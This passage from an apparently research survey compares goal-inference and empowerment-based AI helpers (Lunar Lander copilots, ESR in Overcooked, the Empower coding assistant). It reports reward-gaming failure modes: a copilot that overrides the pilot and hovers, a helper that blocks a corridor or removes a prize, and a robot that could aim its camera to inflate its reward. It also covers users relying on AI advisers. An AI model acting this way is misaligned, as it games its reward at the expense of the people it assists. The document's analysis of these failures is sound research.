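How sure a designer should be of the candidate list depends on how bad a failure would be. In the centre of this grid, empowerment takes 2.23 more steps than inference from a correct list of two goals. If a failure is as bad as 50 wasted steps, inference is better on average as long as the chance that the list leaves out the true goal is below about 10%. If a failure wastes the full 1,000 steps, that chance has to be below 0.5%. Inference therefore suits a helper that fetches one of two tools, where a mistake does little harm, while empowerment is more attractive when a wrong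 guess could leave someone stuck.

### Landing with a copilot

The test with people used Lunar Lander, a game in which the pilot fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The game is hard because the lander moves fast and builds up momentum. The helper is a copilot that can change the pilot's inputs. It receives the lander's position, speed and tilt, along with the pilot's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags.

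Both copilots learned by deep Q-learning and earned reward for landing at the target. One also earned the variance bonus, which was weighted by 0.001 and computed from ten random simulations at each state. A copilot rewarded for landing at a hidden target has to learn where the pilot is heading, so the copilot with the bonus was also doing a form of goal inference. The paper had described combining the two approaches as future work, and a reviewer asked whether this experiment already did so.

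Du and colleagues first tested the copilots with simulated pilots that made different kinds of mistakes. The table shows the percentage of successful landings with the best copilot of each type.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
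| Steers left and right but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that took wrong actions, which did worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. It made almost no difference to the pilot that kept repeating its actions. This may be because the repeating pilot's inputs still showed where it was going, though late, while the other pilot's random mistakes hid its direction.

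Next, 20 people practised for 25 episodes and played 50 with each copilot, without knowing how the copilots differed. The researchers varied which copilot came first so that practice would not favour one copilot. Each copilot had already trained for 500 episodes with the simulated pilot that repeats itself, and kept training with the person.

People landed successfully 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with the copilot that had the bonus, or about 8 and 16 landings in 50 attempts. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.0001). The copilot with the bonus slowed the lander and kept it upright, which gave people more time to steer. The ordinary copilot sometimes swung the lander away from where the person was trying to go, or let it come down too fast.

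The evidence that people felt more in control is weaker. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control of the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it. The p-value was 0.025, but the survey compared the copilots on seven questions, which made a chance difference on at least one more likely. Multiplying the p-value by seven to correct for this gives 0.175, which is not significant. The only rating that still differed significantly was for making parts of the task easier (6.4 with the bonus and 5.55 without it). Some people also commented that they had less control over the side thrusters.

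This is good evidence that the variance bonus improved this copilot, but not that empowerment works better than goal inference for people, since no copilot in the study relied on options alone. One reviewer objected that the study tested the shortcut rather than empowerment itself, and doubted that 50 episodes were enough for the copilots to learn anything from their human partners.

### Why the copilot hovered

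When the weight on the bonus was too high, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because a lander can reach many places from the air but none once it has landed.

The bonus's weight can determine whether the copilot earns more by landing or hovering. As a simplified example, suppose a landing is worth 100 points and ends the game, each step in the air adds a weighted bonus of b, and the discount factor is 0.99. Hovering for a long time is then worth about 100b. The copilot should land if b is 0.1, because hovering is worth only 10 points, but it should keep hovering if b is 2, because that is worth 200. A penalty for running out of time 1,000 steps later would barely matter, because discounting would shrink it to almost zero.

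The way Du and colleagues measured options made this problem worse. Their simulations moved the lander at random, which measured how manoeuvrable it was but not who was controlling it. A copilot that ignored the pilot and kept the lander steady in the air could therefore earn the full bonus. A measure of how much the pilot's inputs affected the lander while the copilot was active would have fallen when the copilot took over.

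### Stepping in only when it helps every goal

A copilot can also use a list of goals without choosing one. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) trained an expert that could see the target in a simulator. It then used the expert's Q-values to compare the pilot's action with the copilot's for every possible target. The copilot takes over only if its action is better for all of them. If its action is better for eight landing sites but worse for a ninth, the pilot keeps control. The copilot can therefore stop the lander from flipping over, but it usually can't steer toward one site.

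Eight people played Lunar Lander alone, with a copilot that was always active, and with one that followed this rule:

| Outcome | Alone | Constant copilot | Copilot with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed at the target | 14.0% | 68.2% | 91.7% |
| Landed elsewhere | 0.2% | 14.4% | 0.0% |
| Crashed or flew away | 85.8% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| Ran out of time | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.1% |

The constant copilot, which learned from an expert's actions with the goals removed, prevented most crashes but often led people to the wrong place or stopped them from landing. *To the Noise and Back* (2023), an earlier study of this kind of copilot, counted floating without landing as a separate outcome. The separate count is useful because a copilot that never lets anyone land can still have a low crash rate.

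McMahan and colleagues write that AvE typically performs worse than methods that infer the person's goal, because it doesn't directly help the person reach that goal. They did not test AvE. Their landing rates are not comparable with AvE's 33% because their participants flew with two joysticks instead of choosing from six actions, and their copilot had learned from 10 million examples of expert play.

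The rule can work even when the list of goals is wrong. In a simulated arm-reaching task, a pilot that sometimes acted at random hit 1.6 targets per minute alone and 3.3 with a copilot that knew the possible targets. The pilot hit 2.9 per minute when the copilot used made-up targets, and 2.4 when the expert had trained on only five fixed targets.

However, requiring an improvement for every goal rules out a lot of useful help. A helper that followed this rule strictly would leave the switch-operated door in Franzmeyer's grid shut, because opening it makes no difference to a person whose goal is on the near side. A helper rewarded for options would open it. Relaxing the rule to allow actions that make no difference for some goals would fix this case, but not one in which opening the door slightly inconveniences someone whose goal is on the near side.

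### Goal inference has improved

AvE's grid used a simple form of goal inference, and newer systems handle both of its failures better. The house-building assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues handled a huge number of possible goals partly because some help requires little knowledge of the goal. It could dig a foundation once the person had outlined it, and leave the details until it had seen more. It also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper and 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate one.

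The person in Minecraft could undo the assistant's mistakes, but the person in AvE's grid could not lift a block off the goal. This difference may matter more than the number of goals. The assistant gets new evidence about the person's goal if they can undo the effects of a wrong guess, but it stops getting evidence if the guess traps them.

Other systems add goals that were missing from the list. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to suggest what a person steering a robot arm might want to do next. After the person opens an oven, for example, it could suggest putting food inside. The system keeps generating suggestions until it estimates that a new one has at least a 95% chance of matching an earlier one. It then compares the person's joystick movements with the movement each goal would require. If no goal fits, it gives full control back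 to the person. Even when the system is confident, it contributes only 10% of the movement, so the person can override it.

In a study with 12 people, this approach reduced the time they spent steering, although the tasks took about as long as they did without help. Eleven preferred it to the alternatives, including direct control. Some complained that a rival system kept interrupting them with the wrong goal. On tasks that were new to the robot, everyone succeeded by the third attempt.

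The 95% figure measures whether the language model has run out of common suggestions, not whether one of them is right, so a person's unusual goal may still be missing. When that happens, Fu and colleagues' system does little harm because the person can steer the arm themselves. But giving control back would not help someone trapped behind blocks they cannot move.

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) also adds and removes candidate goals, using what the person says in conversation. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) handles people who switch goals halfway through a task, but still assumes the robot has a complete list of the goals they could switch to.

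### Combining the two

Du and colleagues suggested a hybrid that infers the goal until the person gets stuck, then switches to increasing the person's empowerment. In their grid, the helper would then remove the block from the goal without having to work out that the goal was there. The hybrid should keep most of the speed of inference, but the helper needs a reliable way to tell when to switch, because someone standing still may be stuck or may have reached the goal.

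A less abrupt version would adjust the balance according to how certain the helper is about the person's goal. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) trains a system to choose how strongly to assist based on the probability it currently assigns to each goal. The system doesn't use empowerment, but a helper could use the same probabilities to decide when to stop pursuing its best guess and start keeping options open.

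Information measures can also make a person's commands more effective without identifying a goal. *First Contact* (2022) trained interfaces that translate signals such as eye movements into actions on a computer, using the mutual information between the person's commands and the changes that followed as the reward. The researchers reasoned that people give less noisy commands when an interface is intuitive, whatever they are trying to do. They checked the measure on 540,000 examples of people using keyboard and eye-gaze interfaces, then used it to train an interface from scratch with real users.

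A closer hybrid of the two approaches would reward the helper for how much information the person's goal gives about the outcome, so that different goals lead to different outcomes. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this reward can be high even when the person always fails. If everyone who wants the left room ends up in the right room, and vice versa, the goal can be inferred perfectly from the outcome. A hybrid therefore also needs to check that the person got the outcome they wanted.

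The switch that Du and colleagues proposed in 2020 still seems to be untested with people. Later trials of empowerment addressed other questions. For example, Ellis and colleagues tested a coding assistant with 18 people, but compared it with an ordinary baseline, not an assistant that infers goals. A direct test would give the same people three helpers: one that infers goals, one that increases options and one that switches between them. In the tasks, some of the people's goals would be missing from the list and some mistakes would be hard to undo.

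## Can empowerment be estimated in images and in language?

Neural networks can estimate effective empowerment well enough to train a useful helper in a small simulated kitchen, but nobody has yet tested that helper with people. Researchers have tested a language assistant with people, but it follows a much simpler rule, which is to write the text that is predictable and then stop.

### Why lists and rollouts break down

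The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every final state after every sequence of actions. This is infeasible when the state is an image, since even a ten-by-ten-pixel black-and-white image has about 10³⁰ possible versions.

AvE's random rollouts don't need a list of states, but they need a simulator and tend to miss outcomes that take many correct steps to reach. The variance of the outcomes is also a poor measure of empowerment when the states are images, because a curtain moving in the wind changes more pixels than a key moving from a table into someone's pocket.

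Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network called a decoder. It looks at the states before and after a sequence of actions and guesses what the actions were. If it guesses well, the actions must have left a clear mark on the world:

I(A;S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | s, S′)

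Here q is the probability the decoder assigns to the actions the agent took. For the recipient at the fork whose choice prevails nine times in ten, the mutual information was 0.53 bits. A decoder that assigns 90% to the action matching the final room gives exactly this figure. One that assigns 70% gives 0.36 bits, and one that always assigns 50% gives zero. A bad decoder can therefore make the estimate too low, but not too high. Mohamed and Rezende used the method for single agents seeking their own empowerment, and its behaviour matched the exact calculation in worlds small enough to check.

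### Picking out the real future

Myers, Ellis and colleagues trained a helper differently in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), uses contrastive learning. A network is given the current situation and several candidate futures, and it is trained to pick the one that actually followed. The others are decoys taken from other recorded moments.

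van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the training loss for this task, called InfoNCE:

loss = −log [exp(x·y) / Σⱼ exp(x·yⱼ)]

Here x is a list of numbers representing the situation, y is a list of the same length representing the real future, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The score for that pairing is the inner product x·y, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

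To do well, the network has to learn how much more common each future is after this situation than in general. Suppose the recipient ends up in the left room 90% of the time after this situation, but the left room makes up 20% of all recorded futures. Its ratio is 90% / 20% = 4.5. If three decoys have ratios of 1, 0.5 and 0, the left room has a 75% chance of being the real future (4.5 out of 6). An optimal network's score for each future equals the logarithm of that future's ratio plus a constant.

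ESR learns three representations:

- φ(s, aʰ, aʳ) represents the current state and both agents' actions, where h is the helper and r the recipient.
- φ′(s, aʰ) leaves out the recipient's action.
- ψ(s₊) represents a future state.

It trains both φ and φ′ to pick out the real future. The first score compares how common a future is after the recipient's action with how common it is overall. The second makes the same comparison without knowing the action. Subtracting one from the other cancels the overall frequency:

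φ·ψ − φ′·ψ = log [P(s₊ | s, aʰ, aʳ) / P(s₊ | s, aʰ)] + constant

The remainder measures how much the recipient's action changed the probability of this future. Its average, apart from the constant, is the mutual information between the recipient's action and the future, given the state and the helper's action.

The table shows this calculation for the recipient at the fork, in bits and with the constant set to zero. The recipient has chosen left, and each room makes up 20% of all recorded futures.

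| Score | Ends up in the left room | Ends up in the right room |
|---|---|---|
| With the recipient's action | log₂(0.9/0.2) = 2.17 | log₂(0.1/0.2) = −1.00 |
| Without it | log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32 | log₂(0.5/0.2) = 1.32 |
| Difference | 0.85 | −2.32 |

The recipient ends up in the left room nine times in ten, so the average difference is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53 bits, which is the correct mutual information. If the helper pushed the recipient into a random room, both scores would be 1.32 and the difference would be zero. The helper therefore does better by leaving the recipient alone.

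### The reward and its constant

ESR uses this difference as the helper's reward and repeats three steps. It records the helper and the recipient acting together, updates the networks' representations, and then updates the helper's policy with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It needs no simulator or list of goals.

Each reward depends on one sampled future, so it is noisy. At the fork, the helper would sometimes get a reward of −2.32 even when it behaved well. Myers and colleagues also tried a formula that averages over futures by assuming that the futures' representations are normally distributed, but it worked less well.

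The constant could cause more trouble than the noise. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) explains that a loss which only compares futures for a given situation leaves an offset that can differ between situations. Such an offset could make a bad situation look better than a good one. ESR also compares situations for a given future and picks the real one. With both comparisons, each of the two scores can be off by only a single constant at the best solution.

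Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if every episode lasts equally long. But if the episode ends when the recipient reaches its goal, a positive constant adds to the helper's total reward with every extra step, so the helper could gain by delaying the recipient. The constant also makes it wrong to read the reward as a number of bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) proposes a change to the loss that removes this ambiguity.

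### More blocks

Myers and colleagues first tested ESR in AvE's grid, where the helper moves blocks out of a simulated person's way. They tested it with the original two blocks, then with 5, 7 and 10.

With two blocks, ESR and AvE ended up with similar rewards, though ESR took longer to learn. With more blocks, ESR did significantly better, and AvE did worse than a helper that moved at random. Goal inference and a method that infers the person's reward function also failed on all but the easiest version.

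An ESR helper did far worse with a discount factor of zero, which counts only the immediate reward, than with a discount factor of 0.9, because clearing a path takes several moves. Leaving the helper's action out of φ and φ′ also hurt performance, mostly in the grids with many blocks. The networks then had to infer what the helper had just done, which made it harder to isolate the effect of the person's action.

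### Cooking with a simulated person

The larger test was Overcooked, a game where two players prepare dishes in a shared kitchen. The recipient was a network trained to imitate human players. The observations are grids with separate layers for the players and objects, not camera pictures, although Myers and colleagues describe the game as image-based. This setting is harder than a grid of blocks and much easier than a real kitchen.

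The table shows the average score with each helper. The ranges are the reported margins of error, and the random helper has none.

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 ± 5.37 | 60.33 ± 0.26 | 36.71 ± 1.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 ± 0.69 | 5.96 ± 0.20 | 5.69 ± 0.93 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 ± 4.08 | 39.24 ± 0.35 | 5.13 ± 1.31 | 69.26 |

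ESR had the highest score in all three kitchens. In Cramped Room, its score was more than twice that of reward inference and almost 18 times that of AvE. But the best alternative there was the random helper, which scored 69.26, and ESR beat it by 32%. ESR also beat the random helper by 21% in Asymmetric Advantages and 40% in Coordination Ring.

The random scores also show that the other methods were weak baselines. Reward inference beat random only in Asymmetric Advantages, by one point. The paper describes AvE as no better than random, but in Cramped Room it was far worse, probably because it got in the recipient's way. These results are good evidence that ESR learns something useful, but poor evidence that rewarding empowerment works better than a competent method for inferring goals.

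The comparison also doesn't show how much of ESR's score came from help. In a narrow kitchen, a recipient that can cook by itself may mainly need its partner to stay out of the way. The comparison doesn't include a helper that stands in a corner, which would have tested this, or one trained on the game's own score, which would have shown how much room for improvement was left.

One behaviour in Coordination Ring suggests that the ESR helper did more than stay out of the recipient's way. The helper waited for the recipient to put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues interpret this as following the recipient's lead. It makes the recipient's choice of pot matter more, which the reward is meant to encourage, but filling the other pot might have produced a dish sooner.

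### What ESR needs

ESR has to observe the recipient's actions because φ takes them as input. This is easy when the recipient presses buttons in a game, but harder in a real kitchen, where the system has to infer each action from video of a moving arm.

ESR also assumes that both agents observe the same state. Myers and colleagues warn that a helper able to restrict its own observations might exploit the reward. For example, a robot could point its camera at whatever the person was controlling most clearly, which would raise its estimate of the person's empowerment without helping them.

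The helper has to learn by trial and error alongside the recipient, and its estimates go out of date as its own policy changes. It can practice clumsily with a simulated cook for thousands of rounds, but a person may not tolerate that. No real people took part in these experiments.

### Estimating what an agent could do

ESR measures what the recipient does with its options, so it doesn't count a room the recipient never enters. Researchers have more recently tried to estimate the maximum, which includes such rooms.

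In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimate empowerment from recordings alone. They train a policy with 50 numbered "skills", or ways of behaving, so that the skills lead to futures as different as possible from one another. Their estimate is the mutual information between the skill's number and the future state. The networks predict where each skill would lead by chaining together recorded steps, without running the skills in the real environment.

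The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze, the estimate is highest at junctions and low in dead ends. It drops sharply at the entrance to a teleporter that sends the agent somewhere random. An estimator like ESR's, adapted to the same recordings, gave a reasonable but noisy map that showed only the coarser trends. Garg and colleagues judged the maps by eye because nobody can calculate the true values in these environments.

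A sensible estimate of empowerment can still work poorly as a reward. When a simulated robot arm lifted a block, its estimated empowerment fell because the gripper had to stay closed to hold the block. If a helper used this estimate for a person's empowerment, it could treat the person picking something up as a loss.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) use learned skills in a similar way, then train a second policy to seek states where many skills work. They tested this method in Craftax-Classic, a survival game with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers each. Early in training, the agent learned to make tools and to build a house at night, when enemies appear.

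The researchers counted only control over the agent's inventory. If they had included health and hunger, the agent could have gained empowerment from a skill that lowered its own health. The designer of a helper would also have to decide which parts of a person's life to count, even with a better estimator. Both methods are for single agents, and neither study trained a helper.

Better estimates also do not settle whether more empowerment is worth having. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, prove that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown goal if the possible goals favour no particular direction. The guarantee fails in continuous worlds, where a state can have unlimited empowerment but offer almost no gain in reward. For example, a dial that sets a room to any of a million temperatures between 20.00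 and 20.01 degrees gives a person almost 20 bits of control, but nobody would feel the difference.

### Writing only the predictable part

Ellis and colleagues train coding assistants without estimating the effects of anyone's actions. Their method, Empower, needs only finished text:

1. Cut a text at some point and treat everything before the cut as what the person has written so far.
2. Use a language model to calculate how surprising the real continuation is. The surprise is −log of the probability that the model gives it.
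3. Find the longest stretch after the cut whose total surprise stays below a threshold η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch and then stop.

For example, suppose the model gives the next three words of a program probabilities of 95%, 90% and 90%, and the fourth 30%. Using natural logarithms, the total surprise is 0.26 after three words and 1.47 after four. If η is 0.32, the assistant learns to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

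These probabilities come from the assistant before training, which is given only the program so far and not the problem the program is meant to solve. The assistant could already predict the text, so it mainly learns when to stop. The language model Gemma-3-27B wrote the 4,138 programs used in these experiments, although Ellis and colleagues describe the training data as human-written text.

The argument for calling this empowerment starts from the definition of mutual information. If A is what the person writes next and S₊ is the later text, then

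I(A;S₊ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S₊, s) ≤ H(A | s)

A person's influence over the later text cannot exceed the unpredictability of what they write. If the next words are almost certain, typing them gives the person little influence, so the assistant may as well type them. The person then takes over where their choice can matter more.

This argument requires several approximations. It uses a language model in place of the person, and the surprise of one actual continuation in place of the entropy, which is the average surprise over all possible continuations. It also sets the discount factor to zero, so it considers only the person's next action.

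### Is this still the same objective?

The bound is less of a problem in the simulated tests, where the programmer cannot change earlier code. The later text always contains what they wrote, so H(A | S₊, s) is zero and the programmer's influence equals the entropy of their next action.

But this means the measure is policy entropy, which ignores the consequences of choices. Choosing between the variable names "total" and "result" counts as much as choosing between two algorithms, if both choices are equally hard to predict. A predictable choice counts for almost nothing, even if its consequences are serious. If most programmers delete a temporary folder at a certain point, the assistant may write the line that deletes it, even for someone who needed to keep it.

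The assistant also never plans to increase the person's options. An ESR helper might spend several moves clearing a path so that the person has more influence later, whereas Empower only imitates predictable stretches of text and gets no feedback on whether the person gained influence. One advantage of Empower is that it doesn't reward the assistant for confusing the person. A helper rewarded for high entropy could benefit from doing so, because a confused person is hard to predict.

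Empower is therefore better described as a rule for when to stop than as a way of maximising empowerment. A closer equivalent of ESR for text looks possible. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) already estimates effective empowerment from written interactions, although it measures the influence of the language agents, not of the people they assist.

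### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems. A large language model played the programmer. In each of up to 50 rounds, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then added up to ten tokens (words or parts of words) of its own.

The table shows how often the final program passed all its tests. The baselines were the untrained assistant, the same assistant limited to short suggestions, and assistants trained on completions of fixed or random length.

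| Simulated programmer | Assistant | With Empower | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

Empower came first in all six pairings, although its lead in the fifth is small enough to be due to chance. It also came first on a measure that penalizes the amount of text the programmer had to read and write.

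The abstract of the October 2025 version gave an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline. The detailed results show gains of 31 to 191% over the assistant trained on 20-token completions, averaging about 107%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the 192% figure.

None of the baselines was a programmer working alone. This matters because the simulated programmers were much larger models than their assistants, with 27 or 70 billion parameters compared with 8 or 14 billion, and a less capable assistant could do well just by interfering less, as in the cramped kitchen.

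Suggestions that are accepted more often aren't always more helpful. The Llama programmer accepted 59% of the short suggestions from the untrained Qwen3-8B and 49% of those from the Empower version, but it solved slightly more problems with the Empower version.

### Eighteen people

In the study with people, 18 participants each worked on one of two Python problems, simulating either a player walking on a grid with lava or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. Each participant spent 25 minutes on the problem alone, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants. The order of the assistants was random, and neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which.

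Both assistants used Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained with Empower. The other was not, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues picked this pair after a pilot study.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found it more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
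| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of 18 people preferred Empower. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.031, which is still significant. The difference in relevance was not significant.

The p-value for the acceptance rates, 0.0002, is about what a test would give if it treated all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. But the suggestions came from only 18 people, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies. Although Empower had a higher acceptance rate, people accepted fewer of its suggestions, about 17 each compared with 21 from the untrained assistant.

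For this study, Ellis and colleagues raised the threshold η from 0.32 to 4. With natural logarithms, a stretch of text now qualified if the model gave it a probability of at least 1.8%, compared with 73% before. Each word in such a stretch can be fairly predictable, but the whole stretch is not what nearly everyone would write. Participants therefore used an assistant that made more decisions for them than "complete the obvious" implies.

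Empower's suggestions were also about half as long and much less frequent. People may have liked it because it stopped at real decisions, or because it interrupted them less. A comparison with an untrained assistant that made equally short and infrequent suggestions would help separate these explanations.

Ellis and colleagues conclude that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. They also present the study as the first evidence that training can make an assistant empower people in a real setting. The study supports the first conclusion better than the second, because it measured what people liked and accepted, not how much control they had.

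Users can even prefer conversations that may disempower them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that a conversation might distort a user's beliefs, or lead them to judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

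## How can more options harm the agent being helped?

A helper can measure a recipient's options perfectly and still earn reward for harming the recipient. In experiments, a helper trained by Franzmeyer and colleagues blocked the corridor to the apple, and Du and colleagues' copilot hovered instead of landing. Extra options can also overwhelm an error-prone recipient or give it the means to harm itself. Small calculations show that the reward formulas favour other harmful behaviours too, but a trained helper would only adopt them if it had the ability and came across them while exploring.

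### Mistaking indifference for choice

Policy entropy can rise because the recipient's actions no longer matter, as in the earlier example of the locked corridor door. Suppose a Boltzmann recipient with β = 1 has four actions, and the first leads to a prize.

| Values of the four actions | Chance of taking the first | Policy entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 95% | 0.38 bits |
| 2, 0, 0, 0 | 71% | 1.32 bits |
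| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 2 bits |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 25% | 2 bits |

If the prize is worth 2, a helper rewarded for the other agent's policy entropy gains 0.68 bits by putting the prize out of that agent's reach and loses almost one bit by doubling the prize's value. The helper could also raise the entropy to 2 bits by making all four actions lead to prizes, but removing one prize is usually easier than adding three.

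The helper has a stronger incentive to remove the prize when the recipient is more rational. At β = 10, the recipient takes the prize almost every time, so its policy entropy is close to zero and the helper gains nearly 2 bits by removing the prize.

Effective empowerment has the same flaw if each action leads to a different room, because its one-step value then equals policy entropy. Empowerment avoids this flaw because it doesn't depend on which action the recipient prefers. It is 2 bits with or without the prize, so the helper has no reason to remove the prize or to protect it.

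In the games that Franzmeyer and colleagues used, policy entropy rose with success. In tag, the recipient's entropy averaged 56.7% of the maximum when it was doing well and 26.9% when it was doing badly. A recipient with several escape routes can take any of them, but one with pursuers close behind has few sensible ways to run. Losing the prize, unlike failing at tag, leaves the recipient with four equally useless actions. Before using policy entropy as a reward, a designer could check how high it is when the recipient has no chance of success.

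### Treating commitment as a loss

Suppose a recipient in a hall has four different choices at every step, which earns the helper 2 bits per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the hall forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits. If the recipient leaves after one step for its goal room, where it has no further choices, the total is 2 bits. The helper therefore gains 18 bits by keeping the recipient in the hall, if it can do so without reducing the recipient's choices there.

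The helper earns reward at every step for the choices the recipient has in the hall, even if the recipient wants none of them. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the single-agent version of this problem, in which an agent may stay in a small area because it can switch between many states there.

Many important human decisions resemble leaving the hall. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family whose holiday options shrink when they have a child, and warns that assistants should not get in the way of such a choice. An assistant that counted only holiday destinations would have a reason to interfere. Counting more of the family's life might change the result, since a child also makes possible many futures that the parents would not otherwise have.

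### Counting variety that nobody wants

An option measure depends on which states the designer treats as different. In the earlier grid example, opening the door increased the number of cells the recipient could reach from six to fifteen, which added log₂(15/6) = 1.32 bits of empowerment. Two light switches that the recipient can set in any combination, wherever it stands, add 2 bits, so a helper that can do only one or the other installs the switches instead of opening the door.

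*Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) gives an extreme example. An agent sets m binary digits that are unrelated to a hidden variable it never observes. It has m bits of empowerment over these digits but learns nothing about the hidden variable. Adding digits raises its empowerment without limit.

A designer can exclude the lights from the state, but the helper will then ignore someone who needs a light to read by. Deciding which differences between states matter requires some knowledge of what people want, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge.

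Another solution is to use the recipient's behaviour to determine which differences matter. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* argues that effective empowerment helps people reach the states they want rather than all states. If a person never touches the switches, the switches add nothing to the score. But they still add to it if the person flips them absent-mindedly. Relying on behaviour also creates a different problem for people with settled habits.

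### Mistaking habit for lack of control

The recipient that could enter any of four rooms but always chose the first had an effective empowerment of zero. Suppose the helper sometimes hides whatever the recipient goes to the first room for, so that one time in ten the recipient goes elsewhere, choosing equally among the other three rooms. The recipient's effective empowerment rises to 0.63 bits per step, or 6.3 bits in total with a discount factor of 0.9, but it has gained no new abilities and now spends time searching.

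Options that people rarely use also add little to effective empowerment. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, one of which has a different effect from the rest. If the agent picks all the actions equally often, the mutual information is about 0.08 bits. Empowerment is 1 bit, because the agent could use the unusual action half the time. If the unusual action were leaving by a fire exit, a helper rewarded for effective empowerment would lose only about 0.08 bits per step by blocking the exit.

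One response is to go back to rewarding the helper for the person's empowerment, which doesn't depend on their habits, but the helper then needs a model of actions the person never takes.

Ji and colleagues use the term "effective empowerment" differently in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, for the influence of a set of skills when each is chosen equally often. This measure is less sensitive to habit and would not fall to zero for a person who habitually uses only one skill, but the helper would need to know what the other skills do.

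*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) instead includes habit in its model of the person. For each possible goal, the person acts out of habit with some probability and otherwise follows a Boltzmann policy aimed at that goal. A person who always enters the first room can still score highly, as long as they would go elsewhere if they wanted something else. The helper still benefits from weakening a habit that gets in the way of the person's possible goals, which seems reasonable if the model is right. But the helper may be unable to tell from someone's behaviour whether they act from habit or because they know what they like.

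### Relying on the helper

A recipient can also lose control gradually by relying on a helper. In August 2026, Oberman modelled this for an AI that can only give advice. In the motivating example, a driver asks an assistant for directions and stops checking them because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows the route turn by turn and could not work it out alone.

In each round of the model, the person follows the advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their reliance then changes:

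ε′ = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Oberman measures the person's power by the best result they could guarantee if the advice were as harmful as possible.

The main assumption is that the adviser can recommend any action the person could take. This is realistic for a language model, which can write almost any text. Oberman proves that, under this assumption, more reliance on the adviser never increases what the person can guarantee, whatever their goal, and can reduce it. Without the assumption, the adviser can lose power as reliance grows. For example, an adviser that wants the person to do A but can only say "do B" is worse off if the person listens.

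Relying on an adviser lowers the payoff a person can guarantee, even when the adviser is kind. Suppose a person can do a hard task they value at 1 or an easy one they value at 0, and would always choose the hard one without advice. With an adviser, they follow the recommendation in a fraction ε of rounds. If the adviser always recommends the hard task, the person gets 1 in every round. But they can guarantee only 1 − ε on average, because they would follow bad advice just as often.

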